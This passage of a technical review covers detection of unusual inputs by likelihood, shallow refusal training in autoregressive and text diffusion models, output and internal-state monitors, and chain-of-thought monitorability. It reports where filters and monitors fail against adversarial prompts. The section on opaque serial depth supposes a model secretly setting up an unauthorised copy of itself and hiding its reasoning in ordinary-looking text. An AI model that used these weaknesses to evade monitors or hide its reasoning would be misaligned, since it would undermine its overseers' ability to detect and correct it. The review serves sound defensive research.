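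Likelihood here is measured in bits per dimension, the average of $-\log_2 p$ over the 3,072 numbers that make up an image, so lower values mean higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs scored 3.464 and images of house numbers scored 2.389, a difference of about 3,300 bits per image in favour of the house numbers. The perplexity, or equivalent number of equally likely values for each number in the image, was 11 for the photographs and about 5 for the house numbers. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension. An alarm set to go off at low likelihood would therefore flag the familiar photographs first.

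The failure lasted throughout training, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models made almost no difference. A Glow trained on pictures of clothing gave higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing, and one trained on celebrity faces gave higher likelihood to house numbers than to faces. But a Glow trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihood to the photographs, so the effect runs in one direction.

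PixelCNN failed too, even though it is autoregressive. It generates an image one pixel value at a time, and the version that Nalisnick and colleagues used assigns an exact probability to every possible value, as a language model does for tokens. The failure therefore can't be due to continuous densities and their units, or to approximate likelihoods. Like Glow, though, PixelCNN models raw pixels.

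Diffusion models fail in the same way. Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, used the ELBO, a lower bound on the likelihood, of a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 and got an AUROC of 0.091 against house numbers. This means a random house number had a higher ELBO than a random CIFAR-10 photograph 91% of the time. With the datasets swapped, the AUROC was 0.990. A loose bound probably doesn't explain the failure, because Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, also found higher likelihoods for house numbers when they estimated the likelihood itself with a deterministic sampler.

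Setting the alarm to go off at high likelihood instead would raise 0.091 to 0.909 but lower 0.990 to 0.010. A developer who does not know what kind of unusual input to expect cannot tell which setting to use.

### Why simple images score well

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the result with a standard identity. If the test inputs come from a distribution $q$, the model's average log-likelihood is

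$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\log p(x)]=-D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)-H(q).$$

The KL divergence measures how unfamiliar the inputs are to the model, which is what the alarm should detect. The entropy $H(q)$ measures how varied the inputs are and does not depend on the model. A set of simple, similar inputs has low entropy, so it can get a high average likelihood despite being unfamiliar.

Even a perfect model has this problem. Suppose 1% of the training images are the same blank image, and the other 99% are spread evenly over 9,900 photographs. A perfect model gives the blank image a probability of 1% and each photograph 0.01%. If a broken camera sends only that blank image, the KL divergence of the camera's output from the model's distribution is 4.6 nats, yet the model gives each input a probability a hundred times that of any photograph.

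The figures for Glow illustrate the two terms. A Glow trained on house numbers scored 2.057 bits per dimension on new house numbers, so their true entropy can't be higher than that. The Glow trained on photographs needed 2.389 bits per dimension for house numbers, so at least 0.33 bits per dimension, or about 1,000 bits per image, came from unfamiliarity. But photographs are so much harder to predict that, even with these extra bits, the house numbers needed fewer bits than the photographs did.

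Experiments on altered images support this. When Nalisnick and colleagues moved the pixel values of images towards middle grey, the likelihood rose. In *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024) blurred CIFAR-10 photographs to make them simpler or added noise to make them more complex, measuring complexity by compressed file size. The simpler versions landed in denser regions of the noise space in all five flow designs they tried.

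If the CIFAR-10 training photographs included nothing like house numbers, a perfect model would give house numbers almost no probability, and the KL divergence would be enormous. The entropy account does not explain why actual models behave differently. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that an imperfect fit is probably part of the explanation.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) show in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that flows can assign high likelihood to images unlike their training data. Each layer of a typical flow hides some of the pixels, often in a checkerboard pattern, and predicts them from the rest. The likelihood is high when these predictions are accurate. The easiest way to predict a pixel is from its neighbours, which works for nearly any picture with smooth areas. A flow trained only on clothing could therefore fill in the hidden pixels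 of handwritten digits.

They also proved that the training objective can't rule this out. For any model and any finite set of unusual images, there is another model with the same density at every training image, and so the same training likelihood, but an arbitrarily high density at the unusual ones. The requirement that probabilities add up to one hardly constrains the density of any particular image, because the space of possible images is so large. The network's design determines which model training produces.

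When Kirichenko and colleagues explicitly trained a flow to give photographs high likelihood and house numbers low likelihood, it separated the two datasets cleanly. But celebrity faces, which were in neither dataset, still got about the same likelihood as the photographs. Such training therefore protects against unusual inputs the developer anticipated, but not necessarily against others.

One remedy for the entropy problem is to subtract the log-likelihood under a second, more general model $r$. The entropy then cancels, leaving an average difference of $D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,r)-D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$. A file compressor can stand in for the second model, because the size of a compressed file is roughly a negative log-likelihood. With this correction, the diffusion model of Heng and colleagues improved from 0.091 to 0.921 on photographs against house numbers, but fell from 0.990 to 0.080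 with the datasets swapped. The result still depended on the distance from the second model, and a compressor is a much worse model of photographs than of house numbers. In the tests by Osada and colleagues, a ratio to a general image model did better than the compressor overall, with 0.75 in one direction and 0.95 in the other.

### The most likely image is not a typical one

Another explanation starts from the difference between a high density and a high chance of being drawn. Take a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 in each of $d=3{,}072$ dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. The log-density at a point $x$ is

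$$\log p(x)=-\frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{2}-\frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi).$$

The density is highest at the centre, where $x=0$. For a random sample, $\lVert x\rVert^2$ is the sum of 3,072 squares that each average 1, so it is close to 3,072. A typical sample's log-density is therefore about $3{,}072/2=1{,}536$ nats below the peak, with a standard deviation of only 39 nats.

The centre is the single most likely point, but nearly all samples lie in a thin shell about $\sqrt{3072}$, or 55.4, away from it. The chance of a sample falling within even half that distance of the centre is below one in $10^{424}$. The density is far higher near the centre, but the shell has so much more volume that it holds almost all the probability. The same thing happens with discrete data. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but that sequence will almost certainly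 never occur.

Statisticians call the region where samples actually fall the typical set. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, argue that house numbers resemble the centre of the bell curve: they have high density under the CIFAR-10 model, but the model never generates them. An alarm should then go off when the likelihood is unusually high as well as when it is unusually low. For a batch of $M$ inputs, their test computes

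$$\hat\epsilon=\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p(x_m)-H\right|,$$

where $H$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the training set. They set the threshold from held-out normal images so that about 1% of normal batches trigger the alarm.

When Glow was trained on CIFAR-10, this test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten. But it flagged only about 20% of batches from CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other objects, even with 150 images in each batch. When Glow was trained on celebrity faces, the test could not detect CIFAR-10 photographs at any threshold, because their average likelihood was closer to the training average than that of new faces.

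The need for batches is also a handicap, because someone who monitors prompts or camera images usually has to judge them one at a time. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that real inputs rarely arrive in groups that are either all normal or all unusual.

A related test measures how far an image lies from the centre of Glow's noise space, and flags images whose distance is not about 55.4. Osada and colleagues found that it scored 0.479 at distinguishing photographs from house numbers, no better than chance. They suggest that house numbers lie farther from the centre because they are unfamiliar but closer because they are simple, and that the two effects happen to cancel.

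Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, attribute the problem to the use of a single bell curve. If the training images form separate clusters, a smooth mapping from one bell curve has to stretch across the gaps between them, and unusual images can fall in those gaps. Using several separate bell curves lowered the likelihood of house numbers, but they trained only on small subsets of the data and had to sort the images into clusters beforehand.

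### Statistics of the path

Heng and colleagues use the path between an image and noise instead of likelihood. They run a deterministic sampler backwards, from the image to the noise. At each step they record the size of the network's noise prediction, which shows how fast the image is changing, and how quickly that prediction changes, which shows how sharply the path bends. They fit a simple distribution to these statistics for normal images and flag any image whose statistics are improbable under that distribution. This is also a kind of typicality test, because either very large or very small values can trigger the alarm.

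One diffusion model can detect unusual images for many different normal datasets. A model trained only on celebrity faces averaged 0.931 over twelve pairs of datasets, with 10 network passes per image. The likelihoods averaged 0.689, needed 1,000 passes and required a new model for each normal dataset. The table compares the methods on three pairs. The typicality figures come from an earlier study that used Glow.

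| Method | Photographs normal, house numbers unusual | House numbers normal, photographs unusual | CIFAR-10 normal, CIFAR-100 unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.091 | 0.990 | 0.521 |
| Likelihood corrected for complexity | 0.921 | 0.080 | 0.519 |
| Typicality test | 0.870 | 0.970 | 0.548 |
| Path statistics | 0.910 | 0.939 | 0.590 |

The last column is probably closest to what a safety team needs, since a dangerous input may have ordinary colours and textures and differ only in content. All four methods score close to chance on this pair. The best method Heng and colleagues list for it, an energy-based model, reached 0.83.

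They also found a flaw in how researchers run these tests. Their diffusion model, trained on a large set of labelled photographs called ImageNet, needs images of 64 by 64 pixels. They therefore had to enlarge the CIFAR-10 photographs, which blurs them, and shrink the celebrity faces, which does not. The path statistics then separated the two sets almost perfectly, with a score of 0.999. The score fell to 0.502 when they gave both sets the same blur, which showed that the alarm had been detecting the resizing.

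### Likelihood in a feature encoder's space

If raw pixels are the problem, another remedy is to compute the likelihood of image features instead. Ding and colleagues run each image through a feature encoder and train a small diffusion model on the resulting vectors. The vectors from their main encoders have 768 numbers, compared with many thousands in an image, so estimating the likelihood takes fairly little computation. Training took about 12 minutes on one consumer graphics card, and the model then scored 1,500 vectors per second.

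They treated ImageNet as normal and tested the alarm on four other collections. For comparison, they used a much simpler alarm that measures how far an image's features are from those of its nearest neighbours in the training set. The last column gives the share of unusual images that the likelihood alarm misses when its threshold lets through 95% of normal images.

| Encoder | Nearest neighbours, AUROC | Likelihood, AUROC | Unusual images missed |
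|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, trained to fill in hidden parts of images | 0.666 | 0.638 | 80% |
| DINO, trained on images alone | 0.873 | 0.872 | 57% |
| DINOv2, its successor | 0.931 | 0.932 | 32% |
| ViT, trained on labelled images | 0.925 | 0.952 | 23% |

Likelihood works well here, but the choice of encoder matters much more than the choice of alarm. With MAE, likelihood scored only 0.414 on one of the four collections, so the original failure returned. MAE learns by reconstructing pixels, and its features may keep much of the low-level detail that caused the flows to fail. With three other encoders, all convolutional networks, nearest neighbours beat likelihood by 3 to 6 points. Adding class labels raised the likelihood alarm's score with ViT to 0.964, the best result in the study, though a method without a generative model reached 0.962.

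An alarm can have a good AUROC and still miss many unusual images. With DINOv2, the AUROC is 0.932, but the alarm misses almost a third of the unusual images while stopping one normal image in twenty.

An encoder helps because it discards the details that make one picture harder to predict than another and keeps what the picture shows. Having fewer dimensions does not fully explain the improvement. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows on feature vectors of 1,792 numbers, more than half as many as in the original images, yet the score for telling photographs from house numbers rose from 0.06 to 0.73, and the scores for the other pairs of datasets were almost perfect.

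The result depends on the encoder having learned the relevant distinctions. Ding and colleagues also trained their model on microscope images of healthy tissue and used it to look for tumours. The likelihood alarm scored 0.894 and 0.815 with two encoders trained on such images, but only 0.613 with DINO, which was trained on everyday photographs. In the ImageNet tests, ViT had been trained on a much larger labelled collection, so it may already have learned to recognise many of the objects that counted as unusual. A developer can't assume the alarm will work as well on inputs that are also new to the encoder.

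The choice of encoder also can't be neutral mathematically, because a nonlinear change of coordinates stretches some regions and compresses others, which can change which of two images has the higher density. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem cite a proof that, for this reason, even a perfect density model can't guarantee detection of unusual inputs. Token probabilities don't have this problem, because renaming the tokens leaves them unchanged.

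### Text diffusion models

A perplexity filter on prompts can protect a text diffusion model without modification, because it uses only the prompt. The model that computes the perplexity can be different from the one that answers. In *Less Diverse, Less Safe*, for example, Qwen2.5-7B scored prompts that attackers had optimised against a Llama model. A developer could put the same filter in front of DiffusionGemma. It would still miss fluent attacks, and it would catch machine-optimised ones only if the strings that work on a diffusion model have perplexity as high as those that work on an autoregressive model.

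It is harder to use the diffusion model's own likelihood. The usual stand-in, the ELBO, adds a third term to the identity above:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\text{ELBO}(x)]=-D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)-H(q)-\text{average gap},$$

where the gap is how far the bound falls below the true log-likelihood. If the gap is wider for unfamiliar text, it would make such text look even less likely and help the alarm. If it is wider for ordinary but difficult text, it would cause false alarms.

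Turok and colleagues' exact replay removes the gap for the masked models it covers, but not the entropy term, which depends only on the texts. Plain and repetitive prompts would therefore still tend to look familiar. A developer could measure how much the gap affects detection by scoring the same ordinary and adversarial prompts with the ELBO, exact replay and a separate autoregressive model, then comparing the three AUROCs.

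## Refusal training when text is not written from left to right

Prompt filters stop only some harmful requests, so developers also train the model to refuse. In autoregressive models, this training mostly changes the first few words of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) calls this pattern shallow safety alignment.

Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a Gemma chat model began 96.7% of its answers with "I am unable". The same instructions were also given to Llama and Gemma base models, which had no safety training. The Llama base model normally gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when its answer had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening cut the Gemma base model's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Training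 on enough ordinary text already teaches a model to continue a refusal, so safety training only has to teach it to start one.

Qi and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the chat and base models at each token of a harmful answer. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. They attribute this to the training examples, because people rarely write answers that begin to comply with a harmful request and then refuse. Reinforcement learning doesn't supply such examples either, because a model that always opens with a refusal almost never starts a harmful answer that it would have to stop partway through.

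Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, trace the pattern to the training gradients. They define autoregressive consistency as the tendency of a model to continue whatever it has begun. In the idealised form, once an answer is long enough, the base model gives the next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, for any small $\epsilon$. Let $p$ be the probability of the correct next token and $z$ the network's raw score for it. The training loss is $-\log p$, and its slope is

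$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z}=-(1-p).$$

Suppose the base model gives the opening "I cannot" a probability of 2%, and each later word of the refusal 95%. Training then pushes on the opening with a strength of 0.98 and on each later word with a strength of 0.05. The model therefore stays close to the base model after the opening, so if an answer starts without refusing, the safety training does little to stop it.

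This explains the direction of the effect better than its size. In two Llama models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5, so later tokens still receive half the maximum push. Lyu and colleagues' theorem also assumes a learning rate so small that it alone keeps the weights close to their starting values throughout training.

Refusal training can affect more than the first few tokens of an autoregressive model's answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly preference training suppresses unsafe text. Averaged over tokens 20 to 100 and over three models, the score was 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with training in stages. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal states can still reveal harmful content deep in an answer, most clearly when the developer inserts the tokens that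 normally open the assistant's turn.

### Monitors that read a stream

Developers often add a separate monitor that checks the answer as the model writes it. *FreoStream* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which the monitor receives the user's request, the text so far and the newest token at each step, and blocks the answer at the first token it classifies as unsafe. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) built such a monitor from 29,000 prompts and responses with labels on individual tokens.

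Checking every token takes a lot of compute, and a half-written sentence is hard to judge. *SentGuard* (2026) therefore checks at the end of each sentence and shows the user only the sentences that have passed. The monitor in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) instead estimates how harmful the likely continuations of an unfinished answer would be. But monitors can intervene too early. *NExT-Guard* (2026) compared monitors with human labels on 300 responses and found that two monitors trained on token labels often intervened near the start, before any unsafe content had appeared.

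All of these monitors are designed for text whose beginning is already complete and will not change. They also rely on the next token depending on the earlier ones, because otherwise they could not give an early warning.

### What changes in a text diffusion model

A masked text diffusion model can fill in any position first, so a sentence near the end can influence one near the beginning. The model also has a provisional version of the whole answer at every denoising step. Researchers have shown that safety training that assumes left-to-right order leaves gaps in such models.

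Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, separated when a token appears from where it appears in the answer. They took two base models without safety training and fixed the sentence "I'm sorry, I can't help you" somewhere in a blank 128-token answer before the models filled in the rest by denoising. The table gives the share of answers that a separate safety classifier labeled harmful.

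| Place of the refusal sentence | LLaDA-8B base | Dream-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| No such sentence | 86% | 66% |
| Start of the answer | 8% | 11% |
| One eighth of the way through | 17% | 25% |
| One quarter | 35% | 36% |
| Halfway | 35% | 49% |
| Three quarters | 42% | 60% |

Even a refusal three quarters of the way through the answer halved LLaDA's rate of harmful answers. In an autoregressive model, a refusal at that point could not have affected the text before it. Some of the drop may come from the classifier, which read the refusal as part of the answer. The opening still had the most influence, so moving to diffusion makes the model sensitive to later text as well as to how the answer begins.

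Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of timing. They let the sampler keep a refusal word at one chosen step if the network already ranked it first somewhere in the answer. This made the base models safer when done in the earliest steps, but made little difference after about step 8. They call this shallow-step alignment.

*A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) found a similar decline by comparing safety-trained LLaDA models with their base model on 150 harmful prompts. At each step, the study measured the KL divergence between the two models' predictions for the next position to be filled, given the tokens already in place, which does not require the likelihood of the whole text. The divergence started high and fell quickly, whether the sampler filled positions from left to right, by confidence or at random. The order in which positions are filled therefore can't be the whole cause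 of shallow refusal.

In practice, current diffusion models often write roughly from left to right. In *Where to Start Alignment?*, Xie, Song and Luo (2025) had LLaDA write 128-token answers in 32 steps, and found that the average position of the newly filled tokens rose almost linearly. The pattern was nearly the same for harmless and harmful prompts. They saw the same tendency in two other diffusion models, Dream and MMaDA. They suggest that a word next to known text is easier to predict than one in the middle of a blank answer. However, an average can hide jumps within a step, and a developer can remove the tendency entirely by changing the sampler.

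Stream monitors can still work on models that write in blocks, because each finished block is final. A monitor for DiffusionGemma could check each 256-token block, much as *SentGuard* checks sentences. It would have to do so before the user sees the block, because 256 tokens is long enough for a complete harmful instruction. To intervene before a block is finished, the monitor would need to assess drafts with gaps or tokens that may still change. Monitors trained on the beginnings of ordinary text have had no training on such drafts.

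### Ending the text wherever harm would appear

A2D trains refusal at every position. Jeung and colleagues take a harmful answer, blank out a random share of its tokens and train the model to put an end-of-text token in every blank. They also train it on safe answers, including refusals of harmful requests, where it must restore the original words as usual. The share of blanked tokens varies from almost none to all, so the model is trained to refuse both at the start of denoising and when much of a harmful answer is already in place.

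They applied this to three models that already had safety training, using 30,000 examples. The table shows the average rate of harmful answers across five groups of test prompts, one with plain requests and four with adversarial ones. Preference training here means the ELBO version of DPO from *LLaDA 1.5*, applied to safety data.

| Training added | LLaDA-8B | LLaDA 1.5 | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
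| None | 60.2% | 58.4% | 40.2% |
| Ordinary refusal examples | 51.5% | 49.6% | 36.4% |
| Preference training | 21.6% | 48.6% | 22.7% |
| A2D | 6.8% | 9.1% | 2.8% |

On plain harmful requests, A2D cut LLaDA-8B's rate of harmful responses from 14.6% to 2.1%. It also damaged other abilities less than ordinary refusal training did. Mathematics scores fell by 0.8 to 2.1 points with A2D and by 4.4 to 10.3 points with ordinary refusal training.

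When Jeung and colleagues used a common word such as "the" as the refusal signal, the model scored 55.7 on a general-knowledge test, compared with 63.2 when they used the end-of-text token. Diffusion models already fill the unused end of an answer with the end-of-text token, so repeating it is not new behaviour. With this token, however, the user may get a blank or broken-off answer with no explanation.

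A2D lowered the rate of harmful answers in all five filling orders that Jeung and colleagues tried, but not equally. On one group of adversarial prompts, LLaDA-8B with A2D gave harmful answers 22.5% of the time when writing from left to right and 8.8% when writing from right to left. The text itself also needs checking, because a model can have a low rate simply because it writes poorly. On the same prompts, Dream without A2D gave harmful answers only 0.6% of the time from right to left, but it was mostly producing end-of-text tokens because it could not write well in that direction.

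The evidence on excessive refusal is mixed. With A2D, the models answered every prompt in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. On 70 longer harmless prompts, LLaDA-8B's answer rate fell from 55.7% to 47.1%, while LLaDA 1.5's rose from 45.7% to 54.3%. Each change amounts to only six prompts.

After A2D training, the probability of the end-of-text token rises when harmful text begins to form, so a developer can also monitor it throughout denoising. The system can even stop before writing a word if the probability at the leftmost blank exceeds 0.9 in the first step. On LLaDA 1.5, this threshold made refusals six times faster and rejected 1.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts. A threshold of 0.8 made refusals 19.3 times faster but rejected more harmless prompts. The monitor depends on the same training as the refusal, so a harmful request that the model fails to recognise will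 probably get past both.

### Training the middle of the answer

Xie and colleagues concentrate refusal training on tokens 20 to 60. They chose this window because it lies beyond the opening words, which outsiders can influence most easily, but early enough to cut a harmful answer short. Their reward compares a refusal sentence $s^{+}$ with a harmful sentence $s^{-}$:

$$R=\max_k\sum_j\log p_{k+j}(s^{+}_j)-\max_k\sum_j\log p_{k+j}(s^{-}_j),$$

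where $p_{k+j}$ is the network's prediction for position $k+j$, and $k$ runs over the possible places in the window. The sums treat the tokens as independent, as the one-step estimate in d1 does. Each refusal sentence finishes with an end-of-text token, and a KL penalty discourages the model from changing elsewhere. Training LLaDA-8B on 3,000 harmful questions took about 12 minutes on two graphics processors.

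For comparison, Xie and colleagues trained another copy in the same way but rewarded refusals at the start of the answer. Averaged over eight sets of adversarial prompts built from the same benchmark, the rate of harmful answers was 73% before training, 30% after training to refuse at the start and 7% after training to refuse in the middle. The model trained to refuse in the middle scored 68.3 on grade-school mathematics, down from 69.8, and 30.4 on programming, down from 32.8. These tests do not measure whether the model had begun to refuse harmless questions.

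Xie and colleagues conclude that the middle of an answer matters more for safety than the opening, which conflicts with Wang and colleagues' results. Wang and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because they placed the same sentence at every position, whereas Xie and colleagues used different wording at the start and in the middle. LLaDA already tended to refuse in its opening words, so training the middle may have helped simply by giving it a second chance to stop. Several of the adversarial sets also targeted the opening, which favours a defence placed elsewhere. Xie and colleagues' method did worst on requests hidden in elaborate stories, with harmful answers in up to about 15% of cases.

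Stopping in the middle of an answer also leaves the earlier text in place. That text may contain dozens of harmful tokens, and Xie and colleagues report that the text after the refusal often becomes incoherent. A2D trains every position, so there is no need to choose a window.

### Keeping a refusal that has already appeared

Wang and colleagues found that safety-trained diffusion models often come close to refusing even when they go on to give a harmful answer. They compiled a list of words that safety training makes more likely, then checked whether any of them ever became the network's most likely word at any of the first 16 positions.

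| Answers | A refusal word ranked first at some step | The sampler kept one | Average duration of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, harmful | 98% | 4% | 7.4 steps |
| LLaDA, safe | 100% | 98% | 21.3 steps |
| Dream, harmful | 96% | 2% | 4.9 steps |
| Dream, safe | 100% | 100% | 18.8 steps |

The first column probably overstates how often the models were about to refuse, because Dream's list includes ordinary words such as "really" and "information". The difference in duration is more convincing.

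Their remedy, RAEC, changes only the sampler and requires no training. In the early steps, it checks whether a refusal word is among the network's top choices for the leading positions. The combined probability of the refusal words must exceed a threshold, and must also exceed that of words such as "sure" by a set margin. If this holds for three steps in a row, the sampler keeps the refusal word. On the HarmBench collection of harmful requests, this reduced harmful answers from 28.8% to 23.3% for LLaDA and from 10.0% to 5.3% for Dream, while mathematics scores fell by about 0.2 points. The improvement is small compared with A2D's.

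*Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models* trains the model to recover at later steps by returning to a safe answer from an intermediate state that already contains unsafe text. A2D's random blanks serve much the same purpose.

### The sampler as part of the safety system

These results suggest that the same weights can be safer or less safe depending on how the developer samples from them. Rahimi, Hirshel and colleagues compared refusal under autoregressive and diffusion sampling in *Step-Wise Refusal Dynamics in Autoregressive and Diffusion Language Models* (ICML 2026). They found that the sampling strategy plays a central role in safety, separate from what the model has learned. They also tracked refusal through the models' internal states and found that some harmful answers showed an "incomplete internal recovery" that was not visible in the text. A detector built on this signal handled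 unseen kinds of attack and added less than a hundredth as much computation as existing defences.

Neither autoregressive nor diffusion sampling is safer in every respect. Many, though not all, adversarial prompts written for autoregressive models have failed against diffusion models. A diffusion sampler can also re-mask an unsafe passage, which *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) combines with adjustments to the model's internal states. However, *DiffuGuard* found that the usual rule of keeping the most confident predictions is biased towards harmful text, and that the tokens settled early largely determine how safe the final answer is. Developers should therefore test refusal in both modes of a model such as Nemotron Diffusion, which can generate either way.

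Diffusion also gives monitors more internal states to check. A masked diffusion model has a state for every blank in its answer before it fills any of them in, while an autoregressive model has no states for the answer before it writes the first token. *Beyond the Prompt*, by Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues, trained simple classifiers on the states for the blanks in LLaDA-8B and on the states for the prompt. Each classifier detected attacks that the other missed. The average success rate of adversarial prompts was 63.3% with no defence, 11.3% with the prompt classifier and 3.3% with both combined, and the system refused fewer than 1% of harmless requests on standard benchmarks.

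Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *D²-Monitor*, follow the internal states through all the denoising steps. At each step they average the states over the text and apply a linear probe, a weighted sum whose sign gives a verdict of safe or unsafe. Let $d_s$ be the distance from the probe's dividing line at step $s$. The monitor counts the steps at which the verdict is close:

$$n_\tau=\sum_s\mathbf{1}\left[\,|d_s|<\tau\,\right],$$

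where $\tau$ sets how close counts as close. Liu and colleagues call these hesitation steps. If there are few, the monitor takes a majority vote of the simple probe's verdicts. If there are many, it passes the stretch of steps that contains them to a larger probe.

The count is a good guide to difficulty. The simple probe's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was about 30 points lower on inputs with the most hesitation than on those with the least. In the WildGuardMix prompt set, 64–88% of the inputs sent to the larger probe were adversarial, compared with 47% of the set overall.

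The table shows F1 scores on this set. "All steps" means the simple probe's input is the internal states averaged over every step.

| Model | Simple probe, last step | Simple probe, all steps | D²-Monitor, best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B base | 83.7 | 85.3 | 89.1 |
| LLaDA-8B | 86.6 | 87.6 | 89.5 |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 87.9 | 87.4 | 89.4 |
| LLaDA 2.0 mini | 76.1 | 79.4 | 83.5 |

Reading all the steps with the same simple probe changed the score by between −0.5 and +3.3 points. The rest of the improvement came from using a larger probe and sending it the right inputs. The monitor uses fewer than a million parameters per input on average, so it can run all the time with little computation. But it counts hesitation over the full series of steps, so it produces a result only when the answer is complete, whereas Hazimeh and colleagues' detector can act before the first token.

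The monitor also transfers poorly to new kinds of prompt. When Liu and colleagues trained it on WildGuardMix and tested it on prompts from real users, it scored between 71.6 and 75.3, against 80.4 for a small language model trained as a safety classifier. Its labels classify only the prompt, so a harmful request counts as unsafe even if the model refuses it. A high score shows that the denoising steps contain information about the request. A developer would need labels on the answers to learn whether those steps also help predict when refusal will fail.

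## Opaque serial depth: how much a model can compute without writing it down

Many language models write out reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Anyone can read this text, whereas a developer needs a trained probe to make sense of a model's internal states. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated monitor that reads the chain of thought and flags suspicious reasoning, so that the developer can block the answer, replace it or review it more closely. The monitor is useful only if the reasoning that matters appears in the text. There is an argument that ordinary language models must write this reasoning down when a task is hard enough.

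### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Nearly all language models are transformers, which process each token through a fixed stack of layers. A layer can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but not what higher layers computed, so intermediate results only move up the stack. Once a result reaches the top, the model can process it further only by writing a token, which it then reads as input.

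This limits how many steps the model can take in a row, not how much it can compute in total. A machine with enough processors can add 1,024 numbers in ten rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on. But suppose the task is to square a number, keep the remainder after dividing by a huge number whose factors are unknown, and repeat this a thousand times. Nobody knows how to do that in far fewer than a thousand rounds, because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

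Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that the most worrying things a model could do in secret, such as setting up an unauthorised copy of itself inside a company, also seem to need many steps in a row, because the model would have to develop and revise a plan. They accept that some harmful actions need very little reasoning.

The argument shows that long reasoning passes through tokens, but it doesn't show that the tokens mean what they appear to mean. In theory, a transformer could hide its reasoning in ordinary-looking text so well that no monitor could detect it. The main reason to expect readable reasoning is that the model learned its words from human writing.

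### From layers to circuits

Counting layers is a crude way to measure how many steps a model can take, because it is unclear what counts as a layer in a new design. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) instead uses circuit depth, a measure from the theory of computation.

A circuit breaks a calculation into simple operations called gates. In their version, a gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to a single number. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. The depth of a network that computes the function $f$ is the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function:

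$$\text{Depth}(f)=\min_{C}\;\max_{P\,\in\,C}\;\text{length}(P).$$

Here $C$ runs over circuits whose size is at most polynomial in the number of the network's parameters, and $P$ runs over the paths through each circuit. Without the size limit, a huge table listing the right output for every possible input would count as a circuit, and it could be much shallower than the network.

Nobody can find the smallest depth for a real network, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound. The network itself is nearly such a circuit. The main adjustment is for sums. A gate can add only two numbers at a time, so a sum of $n$ numbers has depth $\log_2 n$, rounded up.

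Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. The hidden neurons then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Layer | Multiplying | Adding | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
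| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The first layer has only one input, so it needs no addition. Each neuron in the later layers adds four numbers, which takes two rounds. The four neurons in a layer work in parallel, so they count only once, and the total depth is 9.

Opaque serial depth is defined on one circuit that joins all the model's passes. People can read some of the circuit's nodes, and the original input and final output always count as readable. The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth of any calculation that produces a readable node from other readable nodes. Suppose the small network runs three times, with each output becoming the next input. The bound on its opaque serial depth is still 9 if people can read every output, but 27 if they can read only the last one.

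### Gemma 3 and other designs

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds by hand for Google's Gemma 3 family of open language models, counting every token as readable. $T$ is the number of tokens in the context, and the last column uses the longest context each model supports.

| Model | Layers | Bound | Bound at full context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | $4370+8\log_2 T$ | 4,490 |
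| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | $6036+10\log_2 T$ | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | $8482+16\log_2 T$ | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | $11322+20\log_2 T$ | 11,662 |

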